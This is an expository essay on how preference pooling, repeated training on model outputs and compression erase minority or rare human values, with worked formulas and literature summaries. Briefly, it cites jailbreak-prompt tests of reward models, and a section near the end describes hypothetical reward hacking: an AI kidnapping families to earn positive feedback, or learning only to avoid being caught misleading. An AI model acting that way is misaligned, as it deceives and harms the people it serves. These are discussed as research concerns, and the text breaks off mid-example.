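A fine correction survives training more easily if the model already learned it as a concept in pretraining, provided the feedback also shows where the concept applies. The model probably learned the concept of not recommending a therapist to someone who already has one, since people often write about such situations. It learned only part of Ana's exception, because it can't learn from pretraining that she is one of the people tired of this advice.

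Developers could check this before a long training run by correcting the model on a few of Ana's messages and measuring how much its replies change on her other messages and on strangers'. If the replies change a lot for her but little for strangers, that would mean the model already has a suitable concept. If both change a lot, the correction is likely to spread to people who need the advice, and training has to include examples that show whom the exception covers. If both change little, the model will have to learn her exception almost one message at a time, and the exception could easily be lost if training stops early or has too few examples.

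## What pooling many people's judgements does to minority and individual values

Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many people, without identifying who made each comparison. As a result, a model can lose a value it could easily have learned. A large minority can end up with almost no influence on what the model does, even with unlimited data, careful raters and a kernel that treats every component alike.

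### From 60% of raters to 98% of replies

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. In symbols, the usual formula for reward models, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. With enough data, the best fit makes this chance 0.6, so A scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher, as in the earlier example with length. The scores would be the same if every rater wavered and picked A 60% of the time, or if 60% of them always chose A and the rest always chose B. The reward model turns a divided population into a mild preference.

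Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Let q be the probability that the trained model gives answer A, and q₀ the probability before this stage. At the best q, a slightly higher chance of A gains exactly as much reward as it costs in extra divergence:

r_A − r_B = β × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

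Solving for the odds gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1 and an even starting point, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Replies with A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

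Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved this result for RLHF and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 99% of raters prefer replies that recommend a therapist when messages look like Ana's, then at β = 0.1 the odds against the reply she wants are about 10²⁰ to 1.

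Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term for the loss of variety, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL term opposes. The formula supports the second explanation, since weakening the KL term increases the majority's share. But developers can't simply raise β to 1, because that would also weaken the suppression of bad replies. If 95% of raters reject a false answer, a model that initially gave it half the time would still give it 5% of the time after training with β = 1. Slocum and colleagues propose separate settings for how varied the replies are and how close they stay to the starting model.

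The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach, but the stories Slocum and colleagues collected are consistent with the prediction. When they asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it frequently reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, as real prompts do, the majority's choice doesn't always win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions the rater received. The paper proves that a single reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule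 that scores each answer by how often it wins on average against the others.

Take three replies to a message about grief. A recommends a therapist at length, B offers comfort and mentions therapy briefly, and C offers only comfort. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
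| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If raters see every pair equally often, the reward model fits best when it predicts the actual number of wins for each reply. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as the averages in the last column. B scores 0.31 points above A. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give each reply, the trained model gives B more than 95% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If raters had never seen reply C, the model would give A 98% of the time.

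The compromise reply wins here, and the minority gets its first choice. Pooling therefore differs from majority rule, and the outcome can depend on an answer the model will almost never give.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users have low incomes and each gains 10 points from the information, while everyone else loses 1 point, including it adds an average of 1.2 points per user. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so training removes it.

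That calculation assumes people always choose what they prefer, however slightly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average benefit is lost by training for the "mythical user" who best fits everyone's choices. It assumes instead that people choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they care. If the high-income students' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a difference of 1 point, the grant information wins 42% of comparisons instead of 20%. It still loses most comparisons, and training still removes it almost entirely.

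According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooling does no such harm when hidden context shifts people's valuations by random amounts with the same distribution for every answer. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as it is with the grant. They prove that, in their setting, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

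They tested the idea on the full HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves can't tell which instruction a rater was following. The researchers gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful:

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with people about which reply is more helpful |
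|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model lost much of the caution that the harmlessness raters had expressed. The researchers also trained models that predict a spread of values for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the reply explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. So context that nobody recorded can still have a measurable effect. However, the experiment mixed two sets of instructions, and differences between people may be harder to detect.

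### Uniform replies and missing choices

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how varied chatbot replies are. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 25 models in the main analysis. They computed the similarity of each pair of replies from numerical representations of their meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

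These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies expressing different ideas had a similarity above 0.8 because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of their similarity.

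They also re-examined its best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own sample of 750 replies from newer models, 80.5% used the river, and many other images appeared in small numbers. Amplifying a popular answer would produce roughly this pattern. But nobody has asked a comparable group of people for metaphors, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, preference training or something else.

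Their data on human disagreement bear more directly on minority values. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges correlated less well with the average human score when raters disagreed or when the replies were of similar quality.

Part of this drop is probably statistical. An average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary widely, and correlations tend to shrink when all the replies have similar scores. The subsets with the most disagreement also contained only 15 to 120 replies. The comparison is with the average rating, so even a perfect correlation would not show that a reward model had learned what any minority wanted.

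*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined how well reward models match the opinions of particular social groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups poorly, and prompting the models to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

A minority's values can also be lost before judgements are pooled, if none of the candidate answers reflects them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular response to a loss. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. The models' English replies fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region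 that covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

When the researchers drew four candidate replies from a model in the usual way, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A rater who wants a religious reply but sees four secular ones can't express that preference by choosing among them. Standard training methods then failed to learn the preference, even from a dataset designed to include diverse people. Recruiting a wider range of raters won't help much if they all choose from the same narrow set of replies.

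The 41% figure deserves some caution, because people chose from prepared replies while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o judged the results.

### How many directions preferences span

If people's preferences varied mainly in a few ways, a developer could measure those and lose little by ignoring the rest. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* looks for these main directions of variation in 550,000 comparisons between replies. The method subtracts a model's internal representation of the rejected reply from that of the chosen one, then finds the independent directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction then serves as a separate small reward model.

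The researchers tested the first 100 of a model's 2,048 directions. The first direction did best overall, with 73.5% accuracy on a general benchmark, about the same as an ordinary reward model. Other directions did much better on particular qualities. One picked the more humorous reply 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary model. Most of the best directions were among the first 40, and using more than 100 brought little gain.

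The humour result is unlikely to be luck. If all 100 directions performed at chance, the best would score about 65% on 80 test examples, even if the researchers could reverse each one. The ordinary reward model therefore did not capture something that its internal features could express. However, random directions also did well when the researchers used five examples of a preference to weight the 100 directions. On one model, accuracy across five such qualities rose from 71.4% to 84.8% with random directions and to 90.0% with the chosen ones. Much of the gain therefore came from having examples of the specific preference.

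The directions also don't show how many ways people differ. If every rater had made the opposite choice, each difference would change sign and the method would find the same directions. They describe how pairs of replies vary, and preferences enter only later. The paper also derives a link between these directions and the preference that a reward model learns, but the derivation has a sign error. The constant it leaves unspecified is −1/4, and with that value the only solution to its final equation is a reward that is zero everywhere.

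Early in training, a reward model with fixed features learns fastest along the directions in which candidate replies vary most, as do the linear networks that Hacohen and Weinshall studied. It is therefore slow to learn a preference about something that rarely differs between replies.

Vodrahalli and colleagues showed people choices that others had made and asked them to pick the most likely reason from a short list. Participants picked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. A short list of reasons can thus explain most single choices, but this doesn't show whether two people would weigh those reasons the same way.

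### What people say they want

Open questions let people ask for things that no candidate reply contains. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 descriptions of how an AI model should behave, given by people in 75 countries for an earlier survey. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Others disagreed outright about how human-like a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be.

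These percentages understate agreement, because people wrote about 40 words on average and probably didn't list everything they wanted. Not mentioning truthfulness, for example, doesn't mean wanting lies. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately with each other.

Many respondents distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. This distinction would resolve some of the apparent conflicts. Ana doesn't mind the assistant recommending therapy to strangers, and they don't mind if it doesn't recommend therapy to her. People can't express this distinction by comparing two replies unless the request is part of the conversation.

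### The case for pooling

Some disagreement between raters is error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons and that much of this is thought to be random noise, in which case favouring the majority helps filter out mistakes. Suppose everyone wants A, but 40% of ratings choose B by mistake. A model that matched the ratings would give the wrong answer 40% of the time, while one trained with β = 0.1 would do so less than 2% of the time.

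Following the majority also satisfies more people when the disagreement is real but the model can't tell who is asking:

| | Model matches the 60/40 split | Model trained with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, if the 40% are errors | 60% | 98.3% |
| Satisfied, if the 40% really want B | 52% | 59.7% |
| Satisfied among those who want B | 40% | 1.7% |

An assistant that matched the split would often give people the answer meant for the other group. Matching makes more sense when one person sees many replies, as in brainstorming, or asks about the range of opinion. Ana needs an assistant that recognises her request, and one that omits the advice at random is little better for her than one that always gives it.

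A developer also shouldn't meet every minority demand. Some users want help harming others, and a rule that gave full weight to the strongest preferences would reward whoever claimed to care most. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme valuations, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge both effects.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against pooling but accepts that full personalization could trap people in their existing views or make them easier to manipulate. Gârbacea therefore proposes adapting models to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone. People would still have to agree on those limits, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some want them stricter and others looser, so a shared model can't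 satisfy both groups. Gârbacea's argument is more persuasive for style and level of detail, where one user's choice doesn't make others worse off.

The case for pooling is therefore strongest for correcting errors and for setting rules that everyone has to share. It is much weaker when the judgements reflect harmless wishes that the model could recognise.

### Pooling combined with slow learning

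Pooling and learning order can worsen each other's effects. Suppose people like Ana tend to write in a recognisable style. On ordinary messages, 90% of raters prefer a recommendation to see a therapist over plain conversation, so the recommendation scores 2.20 points higher. On messages in Ana's style, 60% prefer plain conversation, so the recommendation should score 0.41 points lower. The reward model therefore has to learn a 2.60-point correction for that style.

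If this correction has the same eigenvalue as Ana's exception, 0.01, the fixed-kernel formula roughly predicts how fast the reward model learns it. By t = 20 the reward model has learned the general preference but only 18% of the correction, so on messages in her style it still scores the recommendation 1.73 points above plain conversation. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, starting from even odds, turns this lead into odds of about 30 million to 1 for the recommendation. The recommendation keeps scoring higher until the reward model has learned 84% of the correction, at about t = 186. If the reward model learns all of it, 98% of the replies are plain conversation.

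Here the reward model has learned slowly and still favours the opposite of what most people who write in this style want, and optimization has made the policy repeat that mistake almost every time. More training would fix this. But if only 20% of these people want plain conversation, even a perfect reward model favours the recommendation, and the policy gives it about a million times as often as plain conversation.

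Regularization, the usual protection against noise, could add to the problem. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a company that collects ratings in San Francisco and Tokyo, finds that the disagreement makes its reward model unstable, and responds with stronger regularization, which pulls the model back towards the majority. This fits the theory of ridge penalties, which shrink small-eigenvalue components most, but Sahoo and colleagues argue for the effect without measuring it.

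No experiment seems to have measured pooling and learning order together. Jiang and colleagues compared finished reward models with human ratings but did not follow the models through training, and the studies of learning order used targets everyone agreed on. A suitable test would plant a preference in artificial raters and separately vary how many raters hold it and how easily the model can recognise when it applies. Checking the reward model and the policy at several points in training would show at which stage the preference disappears.

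## Repeated training on model outputs

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human raters. If that model has lost part of what people wanted, the next model learns from labels that lack it too. One round can still produce a student better than its supervisor, as in weak-to-strong generalization, but further rounds may not help.

### Each round shrinks the small components again

The simplest case is self-distillation, in which a model's predictions become the labels for a new model of the same design, trained on the same inputs. The new model is often more accurate than the first, even though it gets no new information. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains this for regression with a penalty on complex functions.

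In every round, the model reproduces only the learned fraction of each component in its labels, so the fractions multiply. Suppose they stay at 0.95 for the rule, 0.67 for the adjustment and 0.17 for Ana's exception, as in the earlier example with 93 training examples. The last column of the table adds random errors to the human feedback, with a mean square of 2 and the same eigenvalue as the exception:

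| Round | Rule | Adjustment | Ana's exception | Error, accurate feedback | Error, noisy feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human feedback) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

With noisy feedback, the second round cuts the error by more than a third because it removes most of the remaining noise. The third round reverses nearly all of that improvement. With accurate feedback, every extra round makes the result worse. In both cases, Ana's exception is nearly gone after two rounds.

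Constant fractions are a simplification. In the model of Mobahi and colleagues, the developer fixes how much training error to allow, and training finds the function with the smallest penalty within that limit. The labels shrink each round while the limit stays the same, so each new model can drop a larger share of what is left. In the running example, with accurate feedback and a limit of 0.019, the three components shrink to 0.74, 0.12 and 0.0008 after three rounds. From the ninth round on, the model outputs zero for every input. Mobahi and colleagues proved that this collapse always happens eventually unless the limit is exactly zero. With a limit of zero, each model copies its labels perfectly and nothing changes, so the regularization causes the loss and the repetition only compounds it.

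Several mild rounds also differ from one round with a strong penalty. In a single round, the fraction learned of the rule can be at most 100 times the fraction learned of the exception, because the rule's eigenvalue is 100 times the exception's. After three rounds in the table, the ratio of the fractions learned is 187. Mobahi and colleagues proved that such ratios keep growing until close to the collapse, so the model relies on fewer and fewer basis functions (here, the eigenfunctions).

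In experiments on image classifiers with more than ten rounds of self-distillation, accuracy on new images first rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Networks that were trained only once but stopped at the same training loss performed differently on new images.

### A limit for chains of students

Could a long chain of students, each learning from the last, get around the limit on how much one student can improve on its supervisor? Medvedev and colleagues proved that it can't get far. If L is the first supervisor's error, on the same scale as before, the error of every later student is at least

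(1 − √(1 − L))²

and this is never less than L²/4, however many rounds follow. For L = 0.2 the bound is 0.011, compared with 0.034 for a single student. The theorem leaves open whether any chain gets that close, and under the rule of Mobahi and colleagues a long enough chain ends up always answering zero, which has an error of 1.

The proof compares the mean square of the models' outputs with that of the intent, which is 1. If the first supervisor fits the intent as well as its features allow, its outputs have a mean square of at most 1 − L. A student that starts from zero never produces outputs with a larger mean square than its labels, so no later model's outputs can reach a mean square of 1. As with a single student, this limit doesn't apply to models that start from pretrained output weights.

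### Drift towards what the learners expected

If every model in a chain starts from the same pretrained weights, the chain drifts towards the pretrained model's behaviour instead of towards zero. Suppose the pretrained model applies 0.2 of Ana's exception, people's feedback favours applying all of it, and training moves each model one sixth of the way from the pretrained value to the value in its labels. The first model applies 0.33 of the exception, the second 0.22 and the third 0.20, so the feedback has almost no effect on the third model.

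Psychologists know this drift from research on iterated learning, in which each person learns from examples the previous person produced. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule converges to their prior, what they believed before seeing any evidence. Zhu and Griffiths later used this result to infer the priors of language models in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024).

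A small example shows how quickly evidence of a user's intent can be lost. Each learner starts out 90% sure, wrongly, that a user wants advice about therapy. It sees one observation, which supports the correct belief 80% of the time, chooses a belief with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it, and produces one observation for the next learner. The first learner has the correct belief 25% of the time, the second 13%, and all later ones about 10%, the same as with no evidence. If learners always chose the more probable belief, even the first would be wrong every time.

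People behave in a similar way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that when Kalish and colleagues had chains of people pass on a relationship between two quantities, the chains settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they started with. When Simon Kirby and colleagues had chains pass on languages, the languages became degenerate if people only had to learn them, but kept enough structure to express different meanings if people also had to communicate with them.

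*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain of Bayesian learners can avoid this drift and preserve its content indefinitely if each learner gets slightly more training than the one before.

### Rare cases in generated data

In self-distillation the inputs stay the same. When models also generate the inputs, rare cases face a further danger because they can be missing from the generated data by chance. Suppose a pattern makes up one in 10,000 conversations, and each model learns from 10,000 conversations that the previous one generated. Even if the models copy frequencies perfectly, the pattern has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation and an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth. Once it is gone, it can't come back. A pattern that makes up one in 100 conversations is almost certain to survive all ten generations.

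In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses the rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and each later model on text generated by its predecessor. The models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with new errors of their own. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

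Guo and colleagues measured which parts of language disappear first. They ran ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning the original pretrained model afresh each time. For one of the models, they sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and measured the variety, or entropy, within each group. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%, and the rare ones disappeared first. "Wrung" had turned into "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Irregular verbs are a good example of exceptions to a rule because they are correct, everyone agrees on them, and each must be learned separately.

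Filtering the generated text slowed the loss. When another model scored the passages on tasks such as question answering, and only the highest-scoring 70% went into training, irregular forms declined by 15.3%. The filter also maintained a measure of how systematically sentence structure followed meaning, while removing 30% of passages at random did not help. Guo and colleagues compare the filter to the need to communicate in Kirby's experiments. But a filter only protects qualities that raise a passage's score, and respecting Ana's wish would not raise a reply's score on a question-answering test.

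### Keeping human data in the mix

These experiments mostly discard the human data after the first round, which developers have little reason to do. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training repeatedly on model outputs. Each round's new data either replaces the earlier data or is added to it. For linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds under replacement. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round value, because round n supplies only 1/n of the data and its noise therefore adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error. In small language models trained on children's stories, error rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation.

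A result in the same paper suggests that small components may be lost even with accumulation. In a test with photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error, and the generated faces still varied in major traits such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

The running example behaves in the same way. With constant learned fractions, these parts of the human feedback remain after ten rounds:

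| Labels in each later round | Rule | Adjustment | Ana's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's | 0.61 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| All labels so far, including the human ones | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Half human, half the previous model's | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Only human | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

If a fixed share p of the labels is human, the long-run result is the same as training once on human labels with κ/p in place of κ. When half the labels are human, this replaces a κ of 0.05 with 0.1, which hardly affects the rule but nearly halves how much of Ana's exception the model keeps.

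Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites both guarantees of stability and a proof that collapse persists despite mixing. Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

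Newer results mostly support the optimistic view of average error. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's output stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh and real. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that, for a repeatedly fitted Gaussian distribution, the share of real data can shrink towards zero without collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that without any fresh real data, generating ever larger samples can keep the error close to its first-round value but never below it.

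Average error is a poor guide to Ana's case, though. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect average error to stay under control in realistic conditions, but they also expect models to lose some rare cases, and consider it unclear how many and how quickly. They knew of no work that connected this loss to the way data accumulate.

AI feedback on real users' messages is safer in one respect than AI feedback on conversations that a model also wrote. If the AI judge mislabels a real conversation, the conversation is still in the data, and a developer who keeps it can have people label it again. If a model writes the training conversations, conversations like that one may never appear in the data.

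### Pruning and quantization

A developer can also lose small components after training, when compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and quantization stores the weights with fewer digits. Rounding the weights resembles the random changes that damaged the fast waves most in the sine-wave experiments of Rahaman and colleagues.

Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that compression disproportionately harms performance on rare examples. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites later studies of language models that found performance losses on knowledge-heavy tasks, long texts and languages with little training data.

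One possible cause is that pruning methods often run the model on a small random sample, for example 128 texts, and remove the weights that contribute least. Rare words hardly occur in such a sample, so the weights that handle them look useless. *Frequency Matters* (2026) found that a more varied sample protected rare words better but common words somewhat less well. Pruning could remove the weights that handle Ana's exception in the same way if none of the sampled conversations is hers.

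But the newest evidence complicates the claim that rare cases suffer most. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of questions, the compressed models still answered more accurately about common facts than rare ones, but they kept a larger share of the original model's accuracy on rare facts. With half of the weights removed in a regular pattern, this share was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for rare facts than for all facts together. The result was less consistent on a second set of questions.

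Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Suppose a model knows 40% of common facts and 10% of rare ones, and guesses another 5% correctly in each group. If compression destroys half of its knowledge but doesn't affect its guessing, accuracy falls from 45% to 25% on common facts and from 15% to 10% on rare ones. The model keeps 56% of its accuracy on common facts and 67% on rare ones, although it lost the same share of its knowledge in both groups. The rare facts a model knows may also be unusually well stored. In any case, a fact about an obscure person is not an exception to a rule, and a compressed model could keep such facts while losing the exceptions.

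Wu and colleagues also found large changes that did not show in average scores. Even mild compression, which barely affected the standard measures, made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong. In a test of gender stereotypes, one pruned model's overall score changed by only 2.2 points, but its preference for the stereotyped answer fell by 53.1 points in sentences about secretaries, with a wide uncertainty range of about 14 to 78 points. A developer who has checked that a model respects exceptions like Ana's should therefore repeat the check on the compressed version that users will talk to.

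## Whether losing small components of human values would matter

If a model drops Ana's exception, she gets advice she didn't want, which is annoying but hardly a disaster. Some writers on AI safety think that losing a small part of human values could be far worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Human values contain many details that don't follow from any simple rule.
2. Training recovers the simple part of the intent first and may end before it recovers the rest.
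3. A part that adds little to the average error can still matter a great deal.
4. Strong optimization for an incomplete objective leads towards the situations in which the missing part matters.

The first three premises alone imply an assistant that occasionally makes a serious mistake. The claim that people could lose most of what they care about also depends on the fourth.

### Values with many essential parts

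Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another imagined mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not the discovery or the friend, so it produces only the feelings. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

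Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without human-like boredom. It would have to try new things to learn what works, but an efficient optimizer would explore only as much as was useful, then mostly repeat the best option it had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of human evolution. Still, an omitted value sometimes survives as a by-product. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximize it.

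Yudkowsky's examples are also not small components in the sense of the running example. Nearly everyone dislikes endless repetition, and this dislike affects most of what people do, so a model would probably learn it early. The argument requires that some values be both essential and hard to learn, but his examples show only that some are essential.

The related idea of *Complexity of value* is that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of information for it to act acceptably without observing humans any further. A pretrained language model has already learned from a great deal of writing about what people value. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that models therefore learn human values with little extra training. As evidence, Millidge notes that a reward model often needs only a small network, or even a single linear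 layer, on top of a language model.

This is a strong reply to the worry that developers would have to write down every value. But Burns and colleagues found that a model can represent the right answer and still give the wrong one. Pretraining also supplies the values of many people, so feedback still has to determine which values the model acts on.

### A simpler solution that fits almost as well

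The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Many networks do learn broad patterns first, but pretraining can change the order, and with more data or training, networks often learn the rest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' version of the premise concerns a choice between two complete solutions, a simple one that is slightly inaccurate and a complex one that is accurate.

They use singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same function. After n examples, the theory gives each solution a cost of approximately

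n × ℓ + c × ln n

Here ℓ is the solution's average loss per example and c measures its complexity. Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower cost. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so the simple solution wins only while

n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the complexities differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 5,000, and the preference switches near 54,500 examples:

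| Examples | Cost saved by being simpler | Cost of the extra loss | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 100 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 541 | 500 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 60,000 | 550 | 600 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,000 | Complex |

The difference between the two costs is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two solutions, so the switch is very abrupt. At 50,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by more than 10¹⁷ to 1, and at 60,000 they favour the complex one by more than 10²¹ to 1. In the kernel account, the learned fraction of a component rises gradually instead. If an abrupt switch describes training better than a gradual rise does, a developer might see no sign of the finer distinctions until the model has almost enough data to learn them.

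The switch comes later if the two solutions differ only in rare cases. If they differ in one conversation in 10,000, and the simple one's loss is 5 points higher there, their average losses differ by 0.0005. With the same difference in complexity, the switch comes at about 1.4 million examples, including roughly 140 of the rare case.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that with enough data "we will *get what we asked* for". They acknowledge that gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, but they cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then settled on a more complex one that had memorized its training tasks. If the simpler solution also has the lower loss, as the broad solution did in the experiments on harmful medical advice, more of the same data will never move the model to the more complex one.

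Developers can also ask for something different from what they want. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes uses "over-sculpting" for training that fits an AI's desires to its reward so closely that the AI exploits the reward's errors. In his extreme example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback kidnaps people's families to get it. Under-sculpting means stopping this fitting early, so the AI's desires depend more on accidents of training and on vague concepts that may not extend to new situations.

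Byrnes doubts that ordinary early stopping would filter out the reward's errors and nothing else. A model might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people show annoyance when they catch it misleading them. Stopping early would then leave the model with the wrong rule.

He suggests being selective about which updates to allow. In his account of human compassion, people learn what others feel mainly when others are present, and don't unlearn it when they are alone. He doesn't offer this as a complete solution. He also has in mind a future kind of AI that learns its desires separately from its beliefs, so the idea may not carry over to language models.

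### A case that arises once in 10,000 conversations

Suppose the assistant usually suggests that a distressed person talk to a close relative. In one conversation in 10,000, the person's message contains signs that this relative is hurting them. Everyone would agree that the suggestion is dangerous in that case, so withholding it is a fine-grained correction rather than a personal preference.

If a model misses it completely and its output is off by 1 in those conversations, its mean squared error rises by 0.0001. Missing Ana's exception adds a hundred times as much. But squared error measures how wrong the output is, not what happens as a result. Suppose 1% of replies are mildly annoying, and one dangerous suggestion does as much harm as 1,000 annoying replies:

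| | Annoying replies | Dangerous suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 10,000 conversations | 100 | 1 |
| Harm from each | 1 | 1,000 |
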